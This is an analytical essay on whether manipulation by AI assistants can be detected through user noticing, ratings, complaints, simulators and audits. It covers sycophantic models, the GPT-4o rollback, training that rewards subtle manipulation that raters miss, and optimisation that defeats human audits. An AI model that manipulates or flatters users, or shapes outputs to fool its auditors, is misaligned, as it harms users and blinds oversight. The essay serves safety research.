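### Noticing without resisting

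A customer who notices manipulation may still give in to it. In the experiment with the two novels, Werner and colleagues estimate that 36 percent of people would have chosen the other book if the assistant had favoured it. The assistant also swayed people who had noticed that it was steering them, though perhaps somewhat less.

Warnings can lower people's trust in a chatbot without reducing its influence on them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot that treated their behaviour as justified. Some saw a banner throughout the conversation saying that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. They trusted the chatbot slightly less than the other participants did and thought it less objective, but they were about as convinced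 that they were in the right and no more willing to make amends.

The table compares this banner with the forms of help in three of the other experiments.

| Help that people received | Effect on noticing or trust | Effect on influence |
|---|---|---|
| Banner about flattery | Slightly lower trust | No reliable change |
| "Sponsored" labels and a warning | Accuracy in identifying promoted books rose from 17.9% to 35.1% | Share choosing a sponsored book fell from 61.2% to 55.5%, possibly by chance |
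| Alert after a suspicious reply | No detectable increase in flags | Share of manipulative suggestions accepted fell from 71.7% to 53.7% |
| Labels naming the tactic and motive | Trust in the agent's intentions fell from 5.0 to 3.5 out of 7 | Shift in belief fell from 15.3 to 3.3 points |

The alert came from Poonsiriwong and colleagues' monitor, an animated dog that barked at suspicious replies. It reduced the share of people who chose the worse hotel from 50 to 13 percent. People may have resisted without flagging more replies because the dog had already flagged the suspicious ones. When the monitor required people to write an answer before continuing the conversation, the reduction in accepted suggestions was smaller and could have been due to chance.

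Specific help may work better than general help. The banner said only that the chatbot might flatter people, while the labels in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* marked particular words and explained their purpose. But the two experiments also differed in their subjects, agents and measures of influence. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest another explanation: flattery may work by making people feel understood. Their banner did not change that feeling.

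A company trying to detect manipulation needs users to notice it more than it needs them to resist it. If Ruth notices the pressure and buys the expensive plan anyway, she can still tell the company what happened. If she declines because she feels vaguely uneasy, she protects her savings, but the company learns only that it lost a sale.

Even people who know about the manipulation may not mention it. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, only 4.6 percent of messages from people who received the labels questioned or challenged the agent's motives. The figure is low partly because it includes messages sent before the labels appeared. But people were about six times as likely to argue with the content of the advice as to question the agent's motives, so a search of the transcripts for accusations of manipulation would find few.

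People don't always regret their choice when they later learn the truth, either. Salvi and colleagues let people exchange their book for a dollar, and 30 to 39 percent of each group kept it. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, that share fell by only about five percentage points in the groups that had faced persuasion. These people may have been right to keep their books, because the sponsored ones, unlike Ruth's expensive plan, were no worse than the others.

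### Would trained judges do better?

These experiments tested ordinary people, but developers often pay trained raters to judge an AI system's answers. The closest evidence on trained raters comes from two members of Poonsiriwong's team, who read a sample of 150 replies without knowing which ones the script had made manipulative. Using written definitions, each recognised 45 of the 51 manipulative replies and wrongly flagged 2 of the 99 others.

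These two readers did far better than the volunteers. But they had helped design the study, their only task was to look for manipulation, and the chatbot was talking to somebody else. The two researchers who labelled replies for *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* were in a similar position, yet they often disagreed about which tactic a reply used. Expertise seems to help most when the tricks are crude and the reader has a list of them. Professional raters may also have less time for each answer, and a model can learn to mislead hurried raters.

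Short training courses seem to do little to help people tell AI-written text from human writing, a related skill. In studies cited in *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), training raised people's accuracy to only about 55 percent, where guessing would give 50. People who used language models every day for writing did much better and could point to specific clues. Raters with long experience of an assistant might similarly learn its habits, but recognising a machine's style is easier than knowing whether its advice has distorted somebody's judgement.

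### When nobody ordered the manipulation

The volunteers in these experiments had little at stake, since they didn't have to stay in the worse hotel, and most talked to the AI for less than an hour. Salvi and colleagues also asked people not to look up the books online. Ruth has a strong reason to check the charges on her plan, and she can ask her sister about them. But weeks of chat may build more trust than a single session can, so real customers could notice either more or less than the volunteers did.

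A larger difference is that the researchers, like Pi and colleagues, instructed their assistants to manipulate or flatter people. When an assistant learns from approval instead, its reward depends on whether people notice the manipulation. Suppose the savings assistant has two ways to sell the expensive plan. Half of customers notice the obvious method and give it one star, while the rest give it five, for an average of three. Only one in ten notices the subtle method, so it averages 4.6 stars. Training will favour the subtle method even though nobody asked the assistant to hide anything.

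If that is how manipulation develops, the experiments probably overstate how often people would notice it. But this depends on customers giving lower ratings when they notice manipulation, and some people enjoy flattery even when they recognise it. Training may also fail to produce subtle manipulation, as with the GPT-4o update, whose flattery was obvious.

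## What do manipulated people leave behind in complaints, ratings and behaviour?

A customer who notices nothing wrong during a chat may still complain later. Ruth might read her first annual statement, see what the charges have cost her and ring the company. An hour-long experiment would miss that call, but a company with years of ratings, complaints and chat logs might have a record of it. Whether such records reveal manipulation depends largely on the kind of harm, because people who have been convinced of something false are often still pleased with the conversation.

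### How people rate conversations that harm them

The best evidence on ratings comes from users of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations from about a week in December 2025 by their *disempowerment potential*. A conversation has this potential if it could lead the user to a false belief, a moral judgement that is not really their own, or an action at odds with their values.

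Many of these users had asked for the verdict or ready-made message that Claude gave them, so disempowerment is not the same as manipulation. But the two overlap, since false beliefs most often came from flattering agreement, as when Claude told users who suspected a plot against them that their suspicions were "CONFIRMED".

The ratings came from a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users rated thumbs up or thumbs down over about a year. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a larger share of thumbs up than average, whichever of the three harms they risked. The pattern was similar across topics, so generous ratings from people discussing their relationships don't fully explain it.

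The researchers then looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. Users who had adopted a false belief still gave above-average ratings, but those who had judged or acted against their own values gave ratings well below average.

This difference makes sense because someone who thinks Claude has exposed a conspiracy has no reason to mark it down. In the December conversations, such users wrote things like "you've opened my eyes", and some ended relationships or cancelled subscriptions because of their new beliefs. Most expressed no regret. Users who had sent a partner or relative a message Claude wrote often regretted it immediately and said things like "it wasn't me".

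The low ratings are weaker evidence than they seem. The classifier couldn't observe people's values, so it relied on signs such as expressions of regret, and people who write that they regret something tend to give a thumbs down. Somebody who regretted a message a week later and never reopened the conversation would not appear in these figures. The result therefore shows that people who return to express regret give poor ratings, but it doesn't show what share of all those with regrets return.

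For the same reason, Sharma and colleagues think their counts of actual harm are probably lower bounds. They found signs that the user had adopted a false belief in 0.048 percent of the December conversations (about one in 2,100), and signs that the user had acted against their own values in 0.018 percent (about one in 5,600).

Ruth's case looks more like a false belief than a regretted message. She thinks only timid savers worry about charges, and as long as she believes that, her five-star rating is sincere. The company would see a satisfied customer, and if it trained its next assistant on her rating, it would reward the same conduct again.

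A fixed human model may not correct this. The researchers also wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 answers to each, and used a reward model to select the highest-scoring one. They had trained the reward model to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Selecting from more answers, which gives the reward model more influence, didn't reduce the share of disempowering answers or raise it much. The users' ratings might suggest that the reward model would favour such answers, but it didn't clearly favour them or reliably penalise them.

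### Three days in April 2025

Good ratings also helped persuade OpenAI to release the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025. The trial of the update had measured thumbs up and down, preferences between pairs of answers, and how much people used the new version. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports, citing four employees, that users were also more likely to return to the new version each day. None of OpenAI's required pre-release tests measured sycophancy.

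Accounts differ on how clearly the expert testers warned OpenAI. The company wrote that the testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. But three employees told the newspaper that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up an internal chat channel to discuss the model's sycophancy.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained almost immediately that ChatGPT was giving them lots of unearned praise. One user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT said it had potential. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the flattery, and on Monday it began to restore an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

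The public may have caught what the trial missed partly because far more people were using the model. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If one user in 100,000 were annoyed enough to post a complaint, the public would post 5,000, but a trial with 50,000 users would probably produce none. The trial also reduced each reaction to a number, whereas someone who posts a complaint can include the absurd answer, and thousands of readers can then check whether ChatGPT flatters them too.

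The version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic, though less blatantly. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly acknowledged that "the last couple of" updates had this fault, and the restored version, from late March, was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept it because going back further would have undone improvements in mathematics, science and coding. Hundreds of millions of people went on using a model that the company knew had this problem.

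The first traces of more serious harm had come in March, when Altman and other executives received a wave of emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing the mysteries of the universe to them. A search for complaints would have missed these emails. Altman found them odd enough to ask colleagues to investigate, but OpenAI was then checking conversations for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations, and not yet for psychological distress.

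The newspaper eventually found nearly 50 people who had gone through a mental health crisis while talking to ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. After OpenAI replaced the model in August, it examined a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07 percent of users, equivalent to 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI's search could pick up people who had never complained. But the two figures can't be combined into a detection rate, because many of the 560,000 may have been ill regardless of what ChatGPT said to them, and they were using a newer model.

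### How users catch flattery

People can complain about flattery only if they recognise it. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) studied how people recognise it, using posts from r/ChatGPT, a large Reddit forum. They searched for 73 words related to sycophancy and collected 3,600 posts and 140,416 comments that 54,014 users wrote in the second half of 2025.

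Some users noticed stock phrases, such as praise for an "excellent" question at the start of every answer. Others relied on what they already knew. One, who was using ChatGPT to plan a start-up, deliberately proposed bad business ideas and found that it supported them all. Users also compared its answers with books, web searches, rival chatbots or older versions of ChatGPT. Some became suspicious when it reversed its position after they rephrased a question.

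Several of these methods are home-made paired tests, and Ruth could try one on the savings assistant by posing as a confident investor. But she would need a reason to try it, and a customer who already doubts the advice needs the test least. Stock phrases are the only one of these clues that requires no extra knowledge or effort to notice, and a developer can remove them without making the model less sycophantic.

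Noshin and colleagues estimate, using rough word counts, that 9.46 percent of the discussions expressed serious concern about sycophancy and about 1.4 percent dealt with addiction. They found the posts by searching for words like "flattery", so their study shows how people noticed sycophancy, but not what share of users noticed it.

Some people on the forum wanted the affirmation. Users who were lonely, traumatised or struggling with their mental health described it as a support. A company that reads its feedback may therefore find both complaints and thanks for the same behaviour, and some of the thanks may come from the people most at risk from that behaviour.

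### How many complaints would arrive?

Even people who know they were cheated rarely report it. Keith Anderson, an economist at the US Federal Trade Commission, found in *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?* (2021) that only about 5 percent of fraud victims had complained to a government agency or a Better Business Bureau, a private body that handles disputes with companies. Ruth may be more willing to ring the savings company than to write to an agency. But the company sold her a legal product that she agreed to buy, so she may not think she has anything to report.

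Gentle pressure seems to provoke less anger than heavy pressure. In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021), Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz tested *dark patterns*, which are designs that push people into choices they would not otherwise make. Mild dark patterns more than doubled the share of people who signed up for a dubious service, and aggressive ones almost quadrupled it. Only the aggressive ones caused a strong backlash. A company that watches for complaints could therefore easily miss an assistant that nudges its customers, though it would probably catch one that bullies them.

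Suppose the savings assistant has a million conversations a month and harms people as often as Sharma and colleagues found signs of actual harm. Their two rates add up to 0.066 percent, or 660 customers a month, if no conversation shows both kinds of harm. If 5 percent of those customers complain, the company receives 33 extra complaints a month.

Say it also receives an average of 1,000 complaints a month about other things, such as lost passwords and slow payments. This count varies by chance, typically by about its square root, so a normal month might bring 970 or 1,030. The 33 extra complaints would not stand out.

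They become easier to see as the months pass, because the extra complaints add up faster than the chance variation does. With *V* victims a month, a complaint rate *c* and *B* background complaints a month, the company has received *Vct* extra complaints after *t* months, while chance has typically moved the total by √(*Bt*). If the company investigates once the excess is three times that chance movement, it has to wait

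t = 9B / (Vc)²

months. Sorting the complaints shortens the wait. Suppose only 50 of the 1,000 background complaints concern bad advice, and every manipulated customer who complains does so under that heading.

| Share of victims who complain | Wait if the company counts all complaints | Wait if it counts only complaints about advice |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (33 a month) | 8 months | 12 days |
| 1% (6.6 a month) | 17 years | 10 months |

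If the complaint rate falls fivefold, detection takes 25 times as long, because the time needed is inversely proportional to the square of the rate. Mild manipulation is therefore hard to detect from complaints, even if it harms just as many people.

These waiting times are too short. Ruth doesn't know that the assistant manipulated her, so she would probably complain about the charges, and a clerk would file her call under "fees". The company also has to know how many complaints an honest assistant would attract. If it has used the manipulative one from the start, its normal count already includes the 33 extra complaints. Customers also take time to discover the harm. If they typically complain after reading their first annual statement, the assistant will have manipulated another 7,900 or so people before the waiting times in the table begin.

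The background rate also changes. Sharma and colleagues found that disempowerment potential became more common in rated conversations during 2025, but they could not establish why. Better models may make fewer plain mistakes, so users would send less feedback about mistakes. Troubling conversations would then make up a larger share of the feedback even if they were no more frequent than before.

### What the Llama 4 votes revealed

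People can also leave evidence of what swayed them without complaining, if someone records their choices. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website, ask a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The votes determine a ranking that AI companies care about. In spring 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model, which took second place behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. People who tried the version Meta released publicly noticed that it lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style of the one on the website.

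The website's operators then published more than 2,000 of the contests. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), they said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Meta had labelled the model experimental, but many people assumed it was the same as the public one.

The published record allowed outsiders to measure the difference. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, could not use the experimental model themselves, but they had its answers. They gave the same questions to the public version and had another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, decide which answer in each pair showed more of a given trait. For each trait, they then calculated

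strength = kappa × relevance

Here kappa measures how much more often than chance the trait pointed to the experimental version, and relevance is the share of pairs in which the two answers differed in that trait. A strength of 1 means the experimental version showed more of the trait in every pair, and −1 means it always showed less. Strength was 0.97 for wordiness, 0.95 for enthusiasm and −0.75 for conciseness. Someone reading a single answer might have thought it a little chatty, but the two versions were almost perfectly distinguishable across all the pairs.

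This comparison doesn't show that the style won votes. Arena examined that question by adding style to the formula that turns votes into a ranking. As with a reward model, the gap between two scores gives the probability that A beats B. The corrected version splits this gap into two parts:

gap = difference in quality + weight × difference in style

The weight comes from the votes. Suppose A wins 64 percent of its contests with B, a gap of about 0.58 in log-odds. If A's cheerful tone accounts for 0.40 of this gap, the remaining 0.18 would give A only about 54 percent of the votes.

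When Arena corrected for formatting, length, emojis and tone in this way, the experimental Llama 4 dropped in the ranking. Answers with a very positive tone beat neutral ones 64 percent of the time. Arena warns that its analysis is observational, so some of the very positive answers may have won because they were also better. In 10,000 earlier votes that Findeis and colleagues analysed, people favoured longer and more structured answers and, somewhat less strongly, more factually correct ones.

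It is debatable whether Meta's model manipulated anyone, since people may just like emojis. But the case shows that auditors can use records of human judges for some of the work they do with a frozen simulated judge. The evidence was in the pattern of thousands of choices, so the voters didn't need to notice anything. Nobody could run a paired test on those voters afterwards, though, so a statistical correction was used instead.

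The investigation also started by luck, because Meta released a second version that behaved differently from the experimental one and users noticed. If Meta had released the experimental version, the votes would have contained the same preference for enthusiasm, but nobody would have had a reason to investigate that particular model.

### Can software tell who was swayed?

Software that searches chat logs for manipulative language might help a company find suspicious conversations without waiting for complaints, but it is a poor guide to which customers changed their minds. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people ask GPT-4o for advice on everyday subjects such as investing, work and loneliness. In some groups the model had a hidden aim, either harmful or beneficial. Before and after the conversation, each person rated from 0 to 100 how much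 they agreed with a related statement, for example that overworking can improve life outcomes.

The researchers then scored every conversation on nine measures, using prompts from four existing methods of detecting manipulation or judging persuasion. Eight of the measures had almost no correlation with how far people's beliefs had moved (between −0.05 and 0.04). The ninth, a general rating of persuasiveness, had a weak correlation of 0.14.

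The methods may still recognise manipulation despite these figures, because Shen and colleagues measured any change of belief, whatever had caused it. That can include large changes caused by honest advice and leave out manipulation that changed nobody's mind. But the company can't treat the number of flagged conversations as the number of customers harmed, or assume that Ruth is fine because nothing in her chats was flagged.

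Language models did better when the researchers asked them to predict the change directly from the conversation and the person's first rating. Their predictions correlated with the real changes at 0.38 to 0.46, but the best model was still typically wrong by 20 points. Somebody who predicted the average change for everyone would typically be wrong by about 22 points, the standard deviation of the changes. Adding people's personality scores and other personal details didn't consistently help.

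Asking people what they believe before and after is more reliable, and it is how the researchers checked the predictions. The savings company could ask new customers how much a 1.5 percent charge would cost them over twenty years, then ask again once the assistant has advised them. If their answers become less accurate, the company has a warning that doesn't depend on regret or complaints. But it has to ask the first question before the manipulation starts, and it needs some customers with a different assistant for comparison.

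### Effects that nobody thinks to report

An assistant can affect parts of its users' lives that they would not think to connect with it. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week study of 1,364 people. Most of them discussed personal matters every other day with an AI that agreed with them, one that stayed neutral or one that challenged them. A fourth group had no AI.

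Throughout the three weeks, people found conversations with the agreeable AI more helpful than conversations with the neutral one, and felt better after them. They also felt more understood by the agreeable AI, and that feeling grew over time. The sycophantic version therefore scored better on every measure that a company would normally track. When the researchers let another 500 people try all three kinds of AI without labels, 54.6 percent chose to continue with the agreeable one.

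When the researchers asked about other people, those with the agreeable AI were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions, rating them 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. They spent about as much time with others as before, so a record of their behaviour would not have shown the change either. The difference is small, at 0.2 standard deviations, and it's unclear whether it would last or grow.

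No individual could have reported this effect. Someone who enjoyed an evening with friends slightly less than usual could explain it in many ways, and would be unlikely to write to an AI company about it. By the formula for comparing two groups, a company would need about 390 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of this size, and it would have to think to ask them about their friends.

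## Why can an exploit of a human model look like a good outcome?

Some exploits are so absurd that anyone who reads the output will spot them, like the blank answers that one judge approved. But when customers like the tidy letter and nobody complains, the company sees what it would see if the advice were good. We should expect letters like this because a company that searches for the letter its model rates highest is also searching for letters that look better than they are.

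### Searching for whatever looks best

A thought experiment in AI safety takes this problem to its extreme. A superintelligent AI is secretly malevolent, but its designers have limited it to describing possible future worlds to people. If people approve of one, a reliable plan brings it about. The AI's best option is to describe a *siren world*, which looks irresistible to the people inspecting it but hides terrible suffering where they won't find it. This is possible because a whole world contains far more than anyone can check.

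If siren worlds are possible, a program that searches all possible worlds for the one people would approve of most may find one, even with no malevolent AI involved. Siren worlds might be rare, since they have to contain both the suffering and the means of hiding it. But the search can also select a world that hides nothing terrible, as long as everything in it serves to impress the inspector. Such a world, which AI safety researchers call a *marketing world*, may still be a bad place to live.

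Good worlds are at a disadvantage in such a search. One candidate world might be full of free and happy people, and another full of lifelike puppets that display any feeling on command. The puppets can show more of any outward sign of happiness the inspector measures, because happy people don't spend all their time displaying their happiness.

The same thing can happen with savings letters. An honest letter has to explain the charges and can't promise more than the plan will deliver. A letter without those constraints can use the whole page to please the reader. Since the honest letters are a subset of all letters,

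highest score among all letters ≥ highest score among honest letters

The two are equal only if some honest letter scores at least as high as every dishonest one. A model that penalises dishonesty heavily enough could ensure this, but only for the kinds of dishonesty it can detect.

### How widely should the company search?

Suppose that one letter in 10,000 is an *impostor*, a bad letter that scores higher than every good one. If the company generates *N* letters independently and sends the one with the highest score, it sends an impostor with probability

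1 − 0.9999^N

A wider search is also more likely to find an excellent letter. Suppose one letter in 1,000 is excellent and scores higher than all the ordinary ones.

| Letters generated | Sends an impostor | Sends an excellent letter | Sends an ordinary letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 98.9% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 57.2% | 33.3% |
| 2,400 | 21.3% | 71.5% | 7.1% |
| 10,000 | 63.2% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
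| 100,000 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

The chance of sending an excellent letter peaks at about 2,400 letters and then falls. The scores don't show this decline, because generating more letters can never lower the highest score. At 100,000 letters the winner is almost certainly an impostor, but somebody who watched only the scores would think the search was still improving.

The company can avoid much of this risk by not insisting on the best letter. Suppose one letter in 100 scores at least four stars, including all the excellent letters and all the impostors. One in 100 of these acceptable letters is then an impostor. If the company sends the first acceptable letter it finds, the risk stays at 1 percent however many letters it is willing to generate. Decision theorists call this strategy *satisficing*. Its drawback is that only one in ten of the letters the company sends will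 be excellent.

Restricting the choices can also help. If the company's staff write a template with 25 optional sentences, there are 2^25 possible letters, or about 34 million. An unrestricted search over that many letters would find about 3,400 impostors. The template may produce none, because a person has written every sentence and checked that it is true. But a letter made of true sentences can still mislead if it includes the chart and omits the charge.

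The one-in-10,000 rate is invented, and the real rate would be hard to measure because the company can count only the impostors it recognises. A good enough model might have no impostors that beat every good letter. But the calculation assumes that impostors stay equally rare throughout the search, and training can make them common.

### The city's new transit system

Kumar and Garrabrant consider how such a search affects the people who check its results. In their example, a powerful AI system designs a mass transit network for a new city. The developers first try it on made-up data about one city, then on data about a much stranger one. Each time, it produces a sensible-looking design, supported by arguments and statistics. The developers must then decide whether to trust it with the real city.

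Kumar and Garrabrant think that how far we trust a design that looks good should depend partly on whether the system uses a model of people. If the system knows a lot about transport and little about people, a design that looks good probably is good. If it has optimised for a model of human approval, the design may look good because it suits the people judging it. The developers also judge the design by human approval, so their check is no longer an independent audit and is likely to miss the flaws that the model missed.

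Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to preparing for an exam. Marks are a fairly good measure of what students know if they study the subject, but if they study past papers instead, their marks measure how well they take exams, and a very high mark becomes a less and less reliable sign of knowledge.

Bayes' rule gives the value of an audit:

odds that the design is good after approval = odds before × P(approval if good) / P(approval if bad)

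Suppose half of all designs are good, and the auditors approve 90 percent of the good ones and 20 percent of the bad ones. Good designs are then 4.5 times as likely to be approved as bad ones, so an approved design has an 82 percent chance of being good. Now suppose the system has optimised so thoroughly for a model of these auditors that they approve 99 percent of its good designs and 99 percent of its bad ones. An approved design then has a 50 percent chance of being good, the same as before the audit. The auditors are no less competent than they were, but their approval no longer provides any evidence that a design is good.

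Adding auditors may not help much, because they may all miss the same designs. If each of three auditors misses 40 percent of bad designs and their mistakes are unrelated, only 6.4 percent of bad designs get past all three. If they all miss the same designs, 40 percent still do.

Improving the model can make the remaining exploits harder to detect. A crude model of Ruth leads the assistant to write letters that she would find ridiculous, and a spot check exposes them. As the company corrects the model, these exploits disappear, and a growing share of those left are letters that Ruth would also approve. More letters will pass the spot checks, but the company can't tell from this alone how much of the increase comes from better letters and how much from more convincing exploits.

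An assistant that learns from real customers' star ratings also optimises for approval, so asking more customers whether they like its letters isn't an independent check either. But the company can try far more letters on a frozen model than on Ruth, so it is more likely to select one that only seems good.

Kumar and Garrabrant add that avoiding human models doesn't fully restore independence. Developers who repeatedly reject flawed designs and adjust the system gradually select for systems whose flaws they don't notice. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this *outer-loop* pressure weaker than optimising for approval inside the system, which happens much more often. In the impostor calculation, choosing the best of ten designs carries a risk of 0.1 percent, compared with 63 percent for the best of 10,000.

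A more independent audit would use a standard other than approval. An auditor can measure a transit system's journey times and reliability, or calculate that the expensive plan will cost Ruth about $5,000. No similar calculation can show whether a comforting chat helped a lonely person.

Such standards can also be wrong. In the customer-service experiment by Zhou and colleagues, a program passed or failed each conversation by checking the final state of a database. People rated 70.6 percent of the failed conversations as successful, and 33 percent of the passed ones as unsuccessful or only partly successful. The program accepted only one final state for each task, so it could fail an agent that had solved the customer's problem in another way.

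### Can the company make its audits more independent?

One proposal is to test the training method on deliberately distorted approval. For example, a person states their preferences in a hurry or while drunk, and the system optimises for those preferences. The same person then judges the result at leisure or sober. If they still find it acceptable, the method can cope with some difference between what people approve of and what they want. This audit is more independent because the system never optimised for the careful judgement. The company can also distort its model's scores in code, which lets it try many kinds of distortion.

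Wang and colleagues in effect ran this test by adding a bonus to a judge's scores for features such as self-praise. Ordinary training failed the test in six of their eight runs.

Distorted approval is useful for comparing training methods because the company knows exactly what it distorted. But distorted approval can't reveal an error that both judgements contain. Ruth may think that 1.5 percent sounds small whether she is drunk or sober, and however long she has to think. The careful judgement can expose that error only if it comes from someone who understands the charges, such as Ruth after a lesson on how they add up over twenty years.

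The company could also build several models of its customers, train the assistant against half of them and use the others for the audit. This should expose flaws specific to individual models, but not flaws they all share. Zeng and colleagues exposed a problem in a similar way, by changing the simulated customer.

Another response to Kumar and Garrabrant is that dependent audits add some risk, but that this matters far less than training the system well. The response also includes the point that no useful audit is completely independent, because a system can't give people what they want without learning something about them. This second point is clearly right. A transit planner who doesn't know how far people are willing to walk will put the stops in the wrong places. The first point may be right about the overall risk, but a company trying to find out whether it trained its assistant well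 still has a serious problem if its check approves good and bad letters alike.

### Garrabrant and Shah

*Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021) is a conversation about whether developers should try to build highly capable AI that does little modelling of people. The speakers are Scott Garrabrant, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies AI safety, and Rohin Shah, then at the AI company DeepMind.

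In Shah's summary, the main safety reason to avoid human models is that a system that has learned little about people is less likely to manipulate them. The main counterargument is that avoiding human models also rules out human oversight of how the system thinks, because a system overseen this way will probably learn about its overseers to satisfy them. Without this oversight, it might learn to reason in harmful ways that nobody notices.

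Garrabrant thought that both risks deserved some work and that researchers were neglecting the option of avoiding human models. Shah thought that a plan with very little human modelling was much less likely to succeed, and wanted a lot more work on oversight. Shah still favoured steering AI towards fields such as physics and engineering, which need less modelling of people than sales and marketing do.

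The savings assistant works in sales, where good and bad methods are especially hard to separate. There is no sharp line between reassuring Ruth with a clear explanation and reassuring her by leaving things out, so an auditor who has every draft may still be unable to say where honest advice ended. In engineering, deception may stand out because designing a better transistor is very different from fooling the person who inspects it.

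Kumar and Garrabrant go further and argue that a system with an accurate model of people is close to one that manipulates them. This seems too strong for simple models. A police analyst could train a program to predict which crimes detectives will solve without bringing it any closer to planning one they couldn't solve. Likewise, a reward model that scores letters doesn't manipulate anyone. The danger comes from training an assistant to raise those scores, because a trick that works on an accurate model of Ruth will probably work on Ruth too.

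### Would a simulated customer complain?

Unlike a reward model, a user simulator can object during a conversation. If it objected whenever a real customer would, the company could learn of some exploits without waiting for an audit, but most current simulators are too easy to please.

In their customer-service experiment, Zhou and colleagues tested the same agent with real and simulated customers, so differences in its success came from the customers. The agent completed 63.6 percent of the tasks with real people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, completing 77.8 percent with the easiest.

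The simulated customers made the agent's job easier by volunteering details and cooperating when something went wrong. Their politeness couldn't turn a failure into a success, because the program determined success by checking the database. Almost half of the messages from GPT-4o, one of the simulators, contained a polite phrase such as "please" or "sorry", compared with 15.3 percent of people's messages. GPT-4o also almost never replied in three words or fewer, as people often did.

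In one airline task, the customer wanted to change a trip from New York to Chicago. When the agent brought up the wrong booking, a real participant answered bluntly and twice repeated that it was the wrong reservation. When the agent told the simulated customer that a booking was for Seattle and Dallas, the simulator apologised and asked the agent to add three bags to that booking anyway. A company that counted objections would have recorded the simulated customer as cooperative and missed the confusion over the trip.

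The simulators also used accusatory language less often than people did and suggested another approach more often. GPT-4o suggested one in 19.1 percent of its messages, compared with 8.4 percent for people.

The missing dissatisfaction doesn't show up in a survey afterwards. People who had dealt with the agent found it robotic, but GPT-5.1 described it as natural when it rated the same conversations. It overestimated how human-like the agent seemed by 55 percent of the scale, and its ratings of willingness to use the agent again were 0.83 points higher than people's on a five-point scale.

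These results are only indirect evidence that simulators stay silent when real customers would complain. Zhou and colleagues counted words and phrases across all of a customer's messages, without checking whether the agent had just made a mistake. Simulated customers may have complained less partly because the agent made fewer mistakes with them. The human participants were also playing a role and had no real flight to lose, so actual customers might complain more than they did. Nobody had trained this agent to exploit its customers, so the study can't show how a simulator would respond to the kind of pressure Ruth faced.

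### Teaching simulators to object

Telling the simulator to be more difficult didn't make it more realistic overall in a small experiment by Zhou and colleagues. They instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration after mistakes, then tested it on 50 of the tasks. It became less polite, which brought it closer to people. But the share of its messages that expressed emotion fell from 1.3 percent, the same as for people, to 0.7 percent, and its overall match with people's reactions fell from 73.6 to 50.1 out of 100. A better prompt might work.

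Training a model specifically to simulate people may work better. In *ODYSSIM*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue that ordinary chat models simulate people poorly because developers train them to be helpful and agreeable. The researchers therefore trained a small model, OSIM-8B, on 21.4 million interactions from 62 public datasets, including online discussions, chats with AI and role-play. They then used rewards to improve it on 23 tasks, such as holding a difficult social conversation or predicting what a particular person would say.

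The table shows how it did on the earlier study's customer-service tasks, which it was not trained on. The first two rows are scores out of 100. The last row is the average gap between the agent's success rates with the simulator and with people, after grouping tasks by difficulty. The column for people shows how closely separate groups of people matched one another.

| | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-5.1 | Qwen3-8B | OSIM-8B |
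|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match with people's reactions | 93.5 | 87.6 | 88.1 | 80.3 | 93.2 |
| Match with people's survey answers | 97.4 | 74.3 | 72.1 | 72.2 | 70.0 |
| Gap in the agent's success rate (percentage points) | 8.1 | 11.9 | 17.2 | 29.3 | 25.5 |

OSIM-8B's reactions matched people's almost as well as another group of people's reactions did. But its survey answers were further from people's than those of the other three models, including Qwen3-8B, an ordinary chat model of the same size. The agent's success rate with OSIM-8B also differed from its rate with people by about 25 percentage points on average. A company's simulated customer could object about as often as Ruth would, and the company could still be badly wrong about whether the assistant would help her or how she would rate it.

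The match in reactions is less impressive than it sounds, too. It compares how often people and simulators express emotion, make accusations or change their approach. For each of these behaviours, the score is

match = 100 × 2 × (the smaller rate) / (the sum of the two rates)

If people make accusations in 2 percent of their messages and a simulator does so in 1 percent, the match score is about 67 out of 100. If the simulator also makes them in 2 percent, the score is 100, even if it makes them at random. A simulated Ruth could get a perfect score by accepting the bad plan and then making accusations about the spelling of her name. To find out whether a simulator objects to the right things, researchers would have to compare its replies with people's after the same mistakes.

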